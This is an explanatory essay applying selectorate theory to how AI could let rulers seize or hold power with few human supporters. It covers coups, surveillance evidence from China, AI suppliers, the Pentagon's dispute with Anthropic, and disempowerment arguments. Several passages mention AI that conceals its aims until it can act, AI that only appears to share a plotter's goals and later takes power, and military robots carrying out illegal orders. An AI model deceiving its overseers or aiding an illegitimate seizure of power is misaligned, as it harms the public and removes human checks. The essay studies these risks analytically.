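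A plotter with enough loyal AI systems would need few or no human accomplices to seize power. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped, reducing the transitional coalition to a long-term coalition of almost nobody. Forethought thinks that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt this, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

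For this to work, AI would have to outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought described that level of ability as far beyond existing systems. AI has advanced a great deal since then. But the claim about loyal workforces also requires governments and armies to put AI in charge of work that people now do, which no government has yet done on anything near the scale Forethought has in mind.

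Automating the jobs of soldiers and officials would shrink the winning coalition (W) if it took power away from the people they answer to. Losing the soldiers and officials themselves would not in itself shrink W, because most of them were never in it.

### Hadshar's version without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes in *Extreme power concentration* how a few people could come to make all the important decisions without necessarily overthrowing anyone. Hadshar thinks three forces could combine. Some people may use AI to take over institutions, some may become rich enough to bypass them, and the public may lose its ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

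She starts from the premise that large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could do this work, leaders would no longer have to persuade so many people that a project was acceptable.

In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in.

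Selectorate theory does not fit this story neatly. Voters can still remove a president, so the president's winning coalition remains large, but the presidency no longer controls much. An index based on parties and elections might show no change. To apply the theory, one would have to treat the oligarchs as the rulers and ask whose support they need. They might need their engineers, their shareholders or each other.

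Hadshar does not think this outcome is inevitable. Competition between AI companies could give the public access to very capable models, and AI could help many people coordinate. AI would then work like a coordination good, and rulers would have reason to restrict it.

### Coercion

Today the commanders of troops near the capital can often bring down a ruler by keeping their troops in barracks. Ordinary soldiers can do so only by acting together, for example by refusing to fire on a crowd. A commander's power depends on his soldiers obeying him, so he would lose most of it if the ruler replaced them with machines that took orders directly from him. Replacing conscripts, who are outside the winning coalition, could therefore remove their general from it.

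A ruler would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided that other forces stayed out. In the earlier example, each of the two backers might have deserted out of fear that the other would, and a better bodyguard was enough to prevent this. A modest force of reliable machines might also prevent such desertions, making human commanders less essential even while they kept their posts.

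Armies already use AI to find targets and guide drones. The Israeli military, for example, has used a system called Lavender to identify people as suspected militants (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026, *From Democracies to Autocracies*). But people still transport, arm and repair the weapons, and robots cannot yet search a building or hold a city the way infantry can. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

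Someone must also decide whom the machines obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival rushes to deploy military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In effect, the people who wrote and approved the robots' training instructions would have taken over a general's power to refuse.

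### Watching for disloyalty

Security chiefs are powerful partly because the ruler knows only what they report. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) note that heavy censorship can leave a government dependent on its regional officials or security services for information, which they can use for their own ends. According to the same paper, algorithms had begun to replace some of the thousands of party and police workers who censored China's internet by hand.

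The best evidence on whether such technology works comes from China, but it covers systems older than the AI agents of 2026 and measures control of the public rather than insiders.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial recognition. The agencies bought more in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the purchases helped suppress later unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is beyond officials' control. Where an agency's stock of facial recognition was one standard deviation larger, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. The reduction was half or more where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce the effect.

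Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed. But the agencies chose how much to buy, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Beraja and colleagues do not suggest that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

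They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government employs to control the public. It does not show that W fell, because patrol officers were never in the winning coalition. A police chief who controls a city's cameras may be more important than before.

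Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, asks whether better surveillance leads governments to arrest opponents instead of buying public support. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to spend on everyone to keep the mildly unhappy from joining the opposition. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages, by comparing changes in counties that had a working system with changes in counties that did not. This comparison isolates the system's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

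| Stage of the project | What it added | Change relative to other counties |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, completed in some areas by 2005 | Population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring | Security spending 4 to 12 percent higher; welfare spending lower by about 31 million yuan per county |
| Second phase, in about 660 pilot counties from 2008 to 2012 | Street cameras | About 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, against an average of 0.13; 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds |

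Welfare spending still rose in the counties with surveillance, but by less than elsewhere. The evidence for a cut in public goods is less consistent than the evidence for more repression, because education spending, school enrolment and the number of welfare centres showed no clear change. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide.

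In the 2008 model of revolt, a ruler can suppress public goods or supply more of them. These findings add a third option, singling out the organisers. A ruler who can identify them could leave roads and phone networks alone and keep the tax revenue they help to produce.

Digital surveillance in China still needed people to act on it. When a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes how China has combined digital technology with grassroots organisations. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (Chen and Zhan) argues that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it.

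Xu suggests that digital surveillance should make rulers less dependent on human agents and on the army, and so reduce the risk of a military takeover, but does not test this. For a new ruler, the greater benefit might come from using AI to watch the coalition itself. In the model of gradual learning, the ruler recognised three in ten unwanted supporters each round. If AI raised this to nine in ten and nothing else changed, supporters would face these odds:

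| Rounds survived | Risk of replacement without AI | Risk of replacement with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 45% |
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 0.9% |

The first round would be more dangerous for the ruler, because supporters would have more reason to strike before the system exposed them. After that, the survivors would be secure much sooner and therefore cheaper to keep. The calculation assumes that the ruler never mistakes a friend for an enemy, but software that reads generals' messages is unlikely to be that accurate.

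Whoever runs such a system sees the results before the ruler does and could leave out a friend's name. A technician might therefore take the old security chief's place in the coalition.

### Administration

Few officials could bring down a government alone, though the head of the central bank might come close. Officials can bring one down together by striking, and they can weaken a ruler by leaking plans or carrying out orders slowly. The AI agents of late 2026 can do much of a ministry's work, since they can draft documents, write software, check records and work through long tasks with little supervision.

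AI advisers might also ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence that Egorov and Sonin describe, since an adviser with no ambitions of its own could be competent without threatening the ruler. Its advice would still depend on the information it received, and officials could still falsify that information, as when a provincial governor misreports the harvest.

Systems already in use still depend on many people. Sania and colleagues studied several, including licence-plate readers in the United States, a Chinese policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and Sfera in Russia. They conclude that developers, administrators and users all make choices that determine whether a system serves authoritarian ends. People in any of these roles could therefore refuse to cooperate.

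But they also found that users sometimes fail to follow the procedures meant to provide human oversight. An official who approves every recommendation provides little check on the process. A ruler could therefore escape some of the limits that officials impose long before dismissing them, by giving them too many decisions to examine properly.

A ruler would also need people to deal with cases that the system handles badly, repair equipment and negotiate with people who have power of their own. These jobs require far fewer people than a civil service, but some of the remaining staff would be harder to replace than the clerks whose work AI took over.

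### Producing revenue

Workers can deprive a government of revenue by striking or by moving into the informal economy. No single worker is essential, but a ruler who taxes wages has to keep most people working. As in the 2008 model, this dependence gives even a selfish government a reason to keep its citizens productive. Hadshar points out that the reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, which would then resemble oil income.

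This function is probably the furthest from full automation. People still do most of the world's paid work, and the AI industry itself depends on builders, electricians and factory workers. A ruler who seized power today and provoked a long general strike would run short of money, whatever software he had.

Revenue from AI would also create a new dependence on the managers of a few companies, who could agree to stop paying far more easily than a million taxpayers could. The ruler could nationalise the companies, but would then need people who knew how to run them.

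### The new essential supporters

AI could move the power to bring down a ruler from commanders and ministers to the people who supply and operate the machines. Whether these people belong in the winning coalition depends on how quickly they could do damage and how quickly the ruler could replace them.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon the ruler would feel it | How the ruler could become less dependent |
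|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Access, repairs and new versions | At once if the developer hosts the model, later if the ruler has a copy | Keep a copy and use several developers |
| Data-centre operators | Computing, electricity and cooling | Within minutes or hours | Spread the work over several sites |
| Chip suppliers | New chips and spare parts | After months or years | Build up a stockpile |
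| Security staff | The passwords and keys that authorise commands | At once | Divide control among several people |

A chip manufacturer may be vital to a country's economy and still be outside the winning coalition, because the chips already installed would keep working through a crisis. An engineer on the night shift at a data centre, however, could be part of the coalition. If the ruler used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the ruler would no longer depend on the model's developer but would still need the engineer.

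If a ruler divides control of the system among three keyholders and it needs all three keys, any one of them can paralyse it. If any two keys are enough, the ruler can do without one keyholder, but two could conspire to take control.

The operators of a complicated military system might be unusually expensive to keep. Only a few people may be able to run it, which would weaken the loyalty norm because the ruler could not easily replace them. In the square-root version of the basic model, a coalition of ten costs more than three times as much when the selectorate has 20 members as when it has a million. But AI that could train replacements or do the operators' jobs would weaken their position.

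Foreign AI providers are harder to place in the theory because it draws the selectorate from a country's residents. A company abroad could switch off a service that kept the ruler in power, but the ruler could not arrest its managers or offer them a ministry. The company's own government might also order it to cut the ruler off, so a ruler who relied on foreign AI would in effect need that government's support.

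AI may also give a ruler new allies to use against old ones. Kaire (2026) observes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of a commission that oversees China's AI sector, and that the state promotes companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go. This would change who belongs to the coalition without necessarily making it smaller.

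### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A recent American contract dispute shows how a government may respond when an AI supplier sets limits. It is not a seizure of power, but it concerns two of the functions above. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allowed their use for national security but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

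In February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of its products, and the company refused. In early March, Hegseth declared the products a significant supply-chain risk, and his department ordered their removal within 180 days.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models could be a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the decision. The America First Policy Institute defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that officials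 accountable to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. It also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The legal position is not settled. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and called the government's supporting record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since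 2018.

In the theory's terms, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as replaceable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, in an earlier order in the same case, a court called the technology "vital" but described the financial harm to one company as "relatively contained". The army can need AI without needing any particular developer. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had no equivalent substitute, so a supplier's veto depends heavily on what its competitors are willing to do.

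A government that needs up to 180 days to remove a supplier's software could be in serious trouble if the supplier withdrew it during a crisis. The Pentagon's fear of such a withdrawal is reasonable for an elected government at war, but a ruler planning an illegal seizure of power would have the same fear and could use the same remedy.

More generally, Hadshar writes that closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for their leaders to seize power, but may make it easier for the government to abuse its power. Audits for hidden loyalties have a similar drawback, because they could also remove a mechanism that a company had built to stop a government from misusing the company's systems.

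### Could AI systems refuse?

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused an order, developers could train it to refuse as well. Forethought recommends rules requiring models to obey the law and not help anyone stage a coup. Anthropic includes a similar idea in its constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026. It writes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that replacing them with AI could remove this check. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to take part, even if Anthropic makes the request.

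Such a refusal could be more effective than a human one in one respect. A colonel who disapproves of a coup may still join because he expects the other colonels to. Copies of the same model would tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so each copy's refusal would not depend on predicting what the others will do.

But a model that refuses orders is easier to replace than a regiment. A ruler could switch to a more obedient model if one were available. A ruler who had a copy of the original could also have engineers retrain it, unless they refused too. Even a temporary refusal could cause a delay, which matters in a coup that has to succeed overnight.

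Developers also cannot guarantee that a model will refuse when it should. A plot may consist of ordinary-looking tasks, such as moving a convoy or drawing up a list of staff, and a model that handles one of them may not recognise the plot. A rule to obey the law gives little protection once the ruler controls the courts. Good behaviour in tests does not prove that a model will refuse, because researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them, as Forethought notes.

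An AI model's refusal to follow a ruler's orders is better understood as a limit set by the people who trained it, which lasts as long as they, or others with the same aims, control the system. Counting the model as a member of the winning coalition would be misleading, because it has no stake in who rules, receives no private goods and cannot offer its support to a rival.

### Does AI make an autocrat less secure?

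Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI threatens dictatorships as much as democracies. Legal penalties influence people because people want to avoid them, but even harsh ones have no effect on autonomous software. As governments build such software into policing, defence and taxation, Veitch expects them to come to depend on a form of power they cannot hold to account.

Selectorate theory points to a related risk for a dictator who relies on software. The loyalty norm depends on supporters' fear of losing their place in the coalition, so it does not apply to software, which has no place to lose. A rival cannot bribe software, but might be able to take control of it with the right passwords.

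Veitch's conclusion seems too strong for the systems that governments use now. A ruler does not need to punish software that he can switch off or replace, and he can punish the people who operate it. The argument would be stronger if the state could no longer function without a system, or if the ruler could not tell whether it was obeying him. Forethought also warns that someone might seize power with AI that only appeared to share their goals, and later lose power to the AI.

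A more ordinary danger is that a single fault could disable all of a ruler's forces at once. Suppose that ten commanders each have an independent 10 percent chance of turning against him, and that he loses power if at least five do. His risk of losing power is about 0.16 percent. If one AI system controls all ten units and has the same 10 percent chance of failing or obeying somebody else, his risk is 10 percent. That chance would have to be about sixty times lower for the system to be as safe for him as the ten commanders.

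That comparison makes the commanders look more reliable than they are, since they watch each other and may all desert at once. But it shows why a ruler might hesitate to entrust his survival to one system. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers to protect against coups. A dictator could do the same to protect himself from a single failure, though he would then have to keep several groups of engineers and suppliers loyal.

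## What does the theory predict when almost nobody's support is needed?

A ruler who has automated the army and most of the civil service might still need ten engineers, or only one. Selectorate theory can be used to calculate what their loyalty would cost. Its formula for the spending a ruler needs to survive works for any winning coalition (W) from one person up to (S+1)/2, where S is the size of the selectorate. The figures in the table were calculated for this reference, using the same discount factor (δ = 0.9), price of public goods (p = 1,000) and revenue ($1 billion a round) as the earlier comparison of larger coalitions.

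| W | S | Share of revenue spent | Pay per supporter | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | $1.0 million | $101,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.4% | $3.3 million | $333,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3% | $33 million | $33,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | $999 million | $1 million |

A small coalition costs the ruler little if its members are easy to replace. Cutting it from ten people to one saves almost nothing, because the rival's best offer to that one person is also ten times larger. The ruler must still spend at least about 1 percent of revenue. With δ = 0.9, a secure place is worth ten rounds of payments, and if the value of a payment grows with its square root, a one-time payment must be a hundred times the usual amount to be worth ten times as much. A supporter who could receive the whole revenue once will therefore stay for a hundredth of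 it every round.

If a ruler depends on one irreplaceable operator, that operator can demand everything. Any rival would need the same person, so an operator who changes sides is certain to keep the job. This removes the loyalty norm, so the ruler has to match the rival's full offer. The public hardly benefits, because nearly all of the money goes to the operator.

The 100 percent figure holds for any benefit function, because when W and S are both 1, the survival condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published reduces to spending all of the revenue. The other percentages depend on the function. If supporters valued every dollar equally and there were only private goods, the ruler would spend 10 percent of revenue with a huge selectorate and 18 percent when S is twice W. With square-root benefits and less patient supporters (δ = 0.5), the figures would be 25 and 44 percent. The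 ranking stays the same in each version.

A single substitute cuts the ruler's spending from 100 percent to 3.3 percent (or 18 percent if every dollar counts equally). The ruler therefore has a strong reason to train a second operator, and the first operator has an equally strong reason to keep the system too confusing for anyone else to run. The model leaves out the possibility that both operators refuse to work until they are paid more. It also assumes that the irreplaceable operator wants a salary and not the ruler's job.

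The model handles sabotage badly. Suppose a system has exactly two operators and needs both. Under the model's rules, the ruler pays only one of them and spends only about 1.7 percent of revenue, though one would expect each to be very expensive. A challenger must win over both operators to unseat the ruler, so keeping one is enough to block the challenge. In reality, the unpaid operator could switch the machines off even if no challenger were ready. The theory describes supporters who can transfer power to a rival, and it probably understates the price of people who can stop the system from working.

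### When W reaches zero

In the model, a ruler loses office only if fewer than W members of the coalition stay loyal. If W is zero, this can never happen, because the number of loyal members can't be negative. The formula would still give 1 percent, but the survival condition no longer applies and there is nobody to receive the money, so the theory stops predicting any spending on supporters.

S, the size of the selectorate, also loses its meaning. A vast pool of possible supporters lets a ruler reward existing ones less, but only if the ruler has some. Without a coalition, everyone in the country is in the position the disenfranchised were in before.

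Automating the last supporter's job saves the ruler 1 percent of revenue if someone else could easily have filled it, and all of it if not. The financial case for complete automation is therefore weak for a ruler with interchangeable engineers and very strong for one who depends on a single expert. Safety is a better general reason to automate, because a ruler who needs nobody need not fear a coup.

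A winning coalition of zero (W = 0) is a useful limiting case because it removes the only reason in the basic model for a ruler to spend money on anyone. It isn't clear that any ruler could reach it, since a human doctor or bodyguard could still kill the ruler even if machines did everything else.

### Would a ruler without supporters provide public goods?

A ruler with no coalition and no revolt to fear may still want a productive population. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 article, where public goods raise output and therefore tax revenue, such a ruler would increase public goods until

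**N·τ·f′(g) = p**

The ruler spends on public goods such as schools or clinics until the last dollar spent brings in one more dollar of tax, which happens when Nτf′(g) = p. Here N is the number of residents, τ the tax rate, g the amount of public goods, p their price per unit, and f′(g) the extra output per person from one more unit. In the article's example, the ruler stops at 156 units, which cost 31,250 and bring in 62,500 in taxes. Even a ruler who doesn't care about anyone's health or education therefore has a reason to provide them.

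*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), uses the idea of a "stationary bandit" to explain why governments exist at all. Olson had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he stole from them continuously. A roving bandit takes everything, which leaves people no reason to produce. A bandit who settles down can take more in the long run by taxing away only part of what people produce and protecting those who pay.

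Olson calls the ruler's share of any rise in national income an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of the rise will spend on public goods until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars. The condition above means the same thing, since at a tax rate of one half the ruler stops when the last dollar spent on public goods adds two dollars of output. Output net of the cost of public goods would be highest at 625 units, four times what the ruler supplies.

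McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a democratic majority that earns its living in the market redistributes less than an autocrat does, because heavy taxes would also shrink its own earnings. If most voters had no earnings to lose, that restraint would weaken. A majority might then tax the owners of AI as heavily as an autocrat would, which would give the owners more reason to fear elections.

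The stationary bandit needs people to produce something. Suppose that AI takes over part of the economy and that people's taxable output falls to some fraction of its earlier level, whatever the amount of public goods. The ruler's best choice in the illustration falls with the square of that fraction, by this reference's calculation:

| People's output compared with before | Public goods the ruler supplies | Ruler's profit from supplying them |
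|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 31,250 |
| 50% | 39 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 310 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

When people produce half as much, public goods fall by three quarters. The ruler isn't necessarily poorer, because AI revenue could more than replace the lost taxes.

The decline would be smaller if AI also made public goods cheaper. If people's output and the price of public goods both fell to a tenth of their original levels, the ruler would still supply 156 units. Automated teaching and medicine might become cheap enough for this to matter. But once people's taxable output is zero, a ruler who cares only about revenue would not buy public goods even at a very low price.

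AI production needs some public goods, such as peace, power lines and a working port, and people living nearby would benefit from these. They would get little else, because AI production doesn't need services such as primary schools.

Olson compares the autocrat to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that hunts elk. A rancher who finds a better business has no reason to keep buying feed, and a ruler might likewise stop providing for people who no longer pay taxes. Olson also observes that hunter-gatherers had little incentive to conquer other tribes or keep slaves, because captives produced too little to justify guarding them. By the same reasoning, a ruler with a fully automated economy would gain nothing from forced labour. The ruler would then lose one motive for cruelty as well as the motive for care, and neglecting people would be the cheapest policy.

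The stationary bandit's restraint also depends on expecting to stay in power. According to Olson, an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time. Someone who has just seized power may therefore behave more like a roving bandit, and become more careful with the country's wealth only when the danger of losing power has passed.

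### Revolt, foreign powers and succession

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) identify three kinds of threat to a ruler: rivals within the existing order, mass movements and foreign enemies. Automation could remove the rivals but leave the other two threats.

In the article's illustration, a revolt has a 13 percent chance of success with 156 units of public goods, and it would have a smaller chance with only 39. But AI revenue would also make the state a bigger prize. In the illustration, each person loses 7 by rebelling, so a revolt with a 1 percent chance of success would be worthwhile only if winning were worth more than 700, and it is worth about 50. If benefits rise with the square root of wealth, wealth would have to grow roughly two hundredfold for winning to be worth 700. This suggests that a modest improvement in surveillance could offset a very large increase in the prize.

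That calculation treats what people lose by rebelling as constant, which may be wrong for people who have nothing to lose. A selfish ruler could respond by paying everyone a small income and cutting it off for anyone who protests. People would then have more to lose by rebelling, and the payments would not help them organise. Such payments could be a lasting source of public welfare under a ruler with no supporters, but only while the ruler thinks a revolt might work.

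Foreign enemies used to give rulers a reason to look after their people, because armies needed healthy recruits who could read. An automated army doesn't need such recruits, so although a threatened ruler would still provide national defence, which protects everyone, the money for it might come from hospitals.

Foreign governments can also press a ruler to behave better, as they did with King Leopold II of Belgium. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) uses Leopold's rule over the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, as a natural experiment. He needed broad support in Belgium but relied in the Congo on little more than hired gunmen. The campaigner Edmund Morel discovered that Leopold was using slave labour after noticing how lopsided the colony's trade was, since almost the only goods sent there were weapons for the gunmen. As many as ten million people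 may have died under his rule in the Congo.

Leopold gave up the Congo under enormous international pressure, but only after 23 years, and only when people knew that he was terminally ill. It is hard to say whether the pressure or the illness mattered more. He was also unusually exposed to pressure, because he was king of a small parliamentary state that could take the colony from him. A ruler with an automated army and no second country that could take his territory would have less reason to give in.

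The Congo is an imperfect guide to a country without a coalition, because Leopold still needed gunmen to collect the rubber and Congolese people to gather it. Much of the violence served to force the Congolese to work. The case shows how badly a ruler can treat people whose labour he wants but whose support he doesn't need, and is weaker evidence of how he would treat people whose labour has no value to him.

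Illness would matter less to a ruler with no supporters. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold and Mobutu Sese Seko, who later ruled the same country, both lost power when it became clear that they could not go on rewarding the people they relied on. A dying ruler who relied on machines would have no supporters to lose to someone who could keep paying them. The ruler's death would still leave open who controls the machines next. Naming an heir would give that person a reason to hope the ruler died early, while naming nobody could lead to a fight over control.

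Succession also limits how long one ruler's generosity can protect the public. If each new ruler had a 70 percent chance of being generous, the chance of four generous rulers in a row would be 24 percent. Olson thinks uncertainty about succession is one reason autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation.

### The ruler's own values

A ruler with few or no supporters can spend nearly all of the revenue at will. In the third row of the first table, that is $990 million out of $1 billion. In the basic model, the ruler could spend it on vaccines, palaces or an invasion without affecting their survival in power. Selectorate theory therefore explains why the money is available but predicts almost nothing about how the ruler will spend it.

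Bueno de Mesquita argues in his article on Leopold that once a "civic minded" ruler has paid the coalition, he can spend the remaining money on good works. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping as examples. But he thinks that such rulers are rare and that most of those who want to help have bad ideas about how to do so. Mao and Castro seem to have wanted to improve the lives of the poor, yet Mao's Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution caused immense hardship. Other rulers, such as Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Mobutu, looted the state. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that relying on a ruler's civic virtue is risky.

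Leopold is the strongest evidence for that view. In 1886, after the atrocities in the Congo had begun, he backed a large public works programme in Belgium to relieve unemployment. Three years later he supported a Belgian law that barred children under twelve from work. The Congolese would have learned nothing useful from his reputation at home. For the same reason, a politician's good record under an elected government is weak evidence of how he would behave after seizing power.

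Lee and Marcos seem to show that a leader's values can matter a great deal. *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* points out that both men had the political skill to consolidate their authority, and that the Philippines looked more promising at first. The Philippines was the world's second-largest gold producer and, under Marcos, became one of the biggest recipients of World Bank loans. But Lee's Singapore became one of the richest places in Asia.

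The theory suggests another explanation, however, which is that the two men relied on different sources of revenue. Marcos had gold and foreign loans, which are free resources or close to them. Lee's city had no comparable mineral wealth, so he needed productive workers and foreign investors. If that difference explains much of the result, even Lee's example is poor evidence for how a ruler would behave once machines supplied the revenue. Both men also had coalitions to satisfy, unlike a ruler with W = 0.

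A ruler's mistakes also matter more when nobody can remove him. In an ordinary autocracy, a disastrous policy gives insiders a reason to look for a replacement. A well-meaning ruler who needed no insiders could continue a policy as disastrous as the Great Leap Forward for as long as he believed in it.

### Three arguments about losing the need for people

Several writers reached similar conclusions in 2025 without starting from selectorate theory. They argue that governments and companies have treated people fairly well because they needed them, and that AI could end that need.

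*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without a seizure of power or even a plot. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. The economy needs workers, who have received around 60 percent of national income in the United States for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials to interpret the law, and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI gradually takes over these roles, economic and state institutions may carry on with less and less reason to serve anybody.

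This could happen in a prosperous country. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people who keep their wealth while losing influence and people who can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the milder outcome, citizens might live comfortably on state payments, but they would depend on that money and have no economic power over the state.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI would weaken the first reason as oil does, but more thoroughly, since it could also replace the people who run the bureaucracy and the army. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries because oil eventually runs out, but a state living on AI would have no such deadline.

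Drago and Laine argue that even if parents want human teachers, neither the state nor unemployed parents would have both the money and the motive to pay for the school. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about three quarters of its revenue from oil.

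*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the most extreme version, which it presents as a tail risk and not a forecast. Even feudal lords depended on peasants, stewards and blacksmiths, and this tied them to their communities. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and build its houses. The family no longer sells anything, so there are no transactions to tax, and it has no material reason to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho doubts that conscience would lead the family to pay, because people who never meet the poor are unlikely to feel much for them.

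All three arguments, like the ruler's condition for supplying public goods, depend on how much those goods add to revenue. In that model, if f′(g) is zero, healthier and better-educated people add nothing to revenue, and a purely self-interested government has no economic reason to invest in them.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is less convincing for elected governments. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 model, revenue does not depend on anybody's work, yet a ruler with a coalition of 250,000 still spends almost everything on public goods. A president who needs votes has to please voters even if they are all unemployed. AI revenue alone therefore would not produce the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. For that, people who are no longer useful must also lose the ability to remove their leaders. Drago and Laine make this step explicit, writing that the "keys to power" could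 run through land, capital and control of AI. This is plausible, but the loss of taxes does not establish that the winning coalition would shrink in this way.

Even a ruler with no reason to help people might choose to help them. The 2025 arguments partly explain why he wouldn't by pointing to competition. Drago and Laine expect that a state which taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind states that didn't. Generosity would then put a state at risk, much as neglecting his generals puts an autocrat at risk when a rival can make them offers. But this pressure depends on close competitors, so a ruler with no serious rival at home or abroad would be equally safe whether or not he was generous.

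Carvalho accepts that the danger would be smaller if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, since a few companies could no longer threaten to withhold it. He thinks the loss of mutual dependence would remain. That may be too pessimistic, because people who owned capable AI could produce something worth taxing and might also be harder to suppress.

### Would generosity be cheap?

One reply to these arguments is that AI could make the state so rich that looking after everyone would take only a tiny share of its revenue. In the earlier comparison, a ruler with a coalition of 250,000 spent $945 million of the state's $1 billion revenue on public goods. If revenue grew a hundredfold, the same public goods would take less than 1 percent of it.

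Whether the ruler would pay depends on what else he wants. Suppose that he values his own projects by the square root of what he spends on them, and values spending on the public in the same way but with only a tenth of the weight. By this reference's calculation, he gives the public just under 1 percent of revenue, whatever the total. With $1 billion that is about $10 million, and with $100 billion it is $990 million, slightly more than the large coalition received before. A ruler who cares only a little could thus keep people about as well off as a democracy did in a poorer age. (A democracy with the same $100 billion would give them nearly a hundred times as much.)

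The result changes if each extra dollar for the ruler's own projects is worth as much to him as the last. He then gives the public a fixed amount and spends all new wealth on the projects. If he cares nothing for the public, he gives it nothing, however wealthy he becomes. Olson observed that most of the cost of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which has no obvious limit, rather than from their palaces. Drago and Laine mention colonising Mars as another such ambition.

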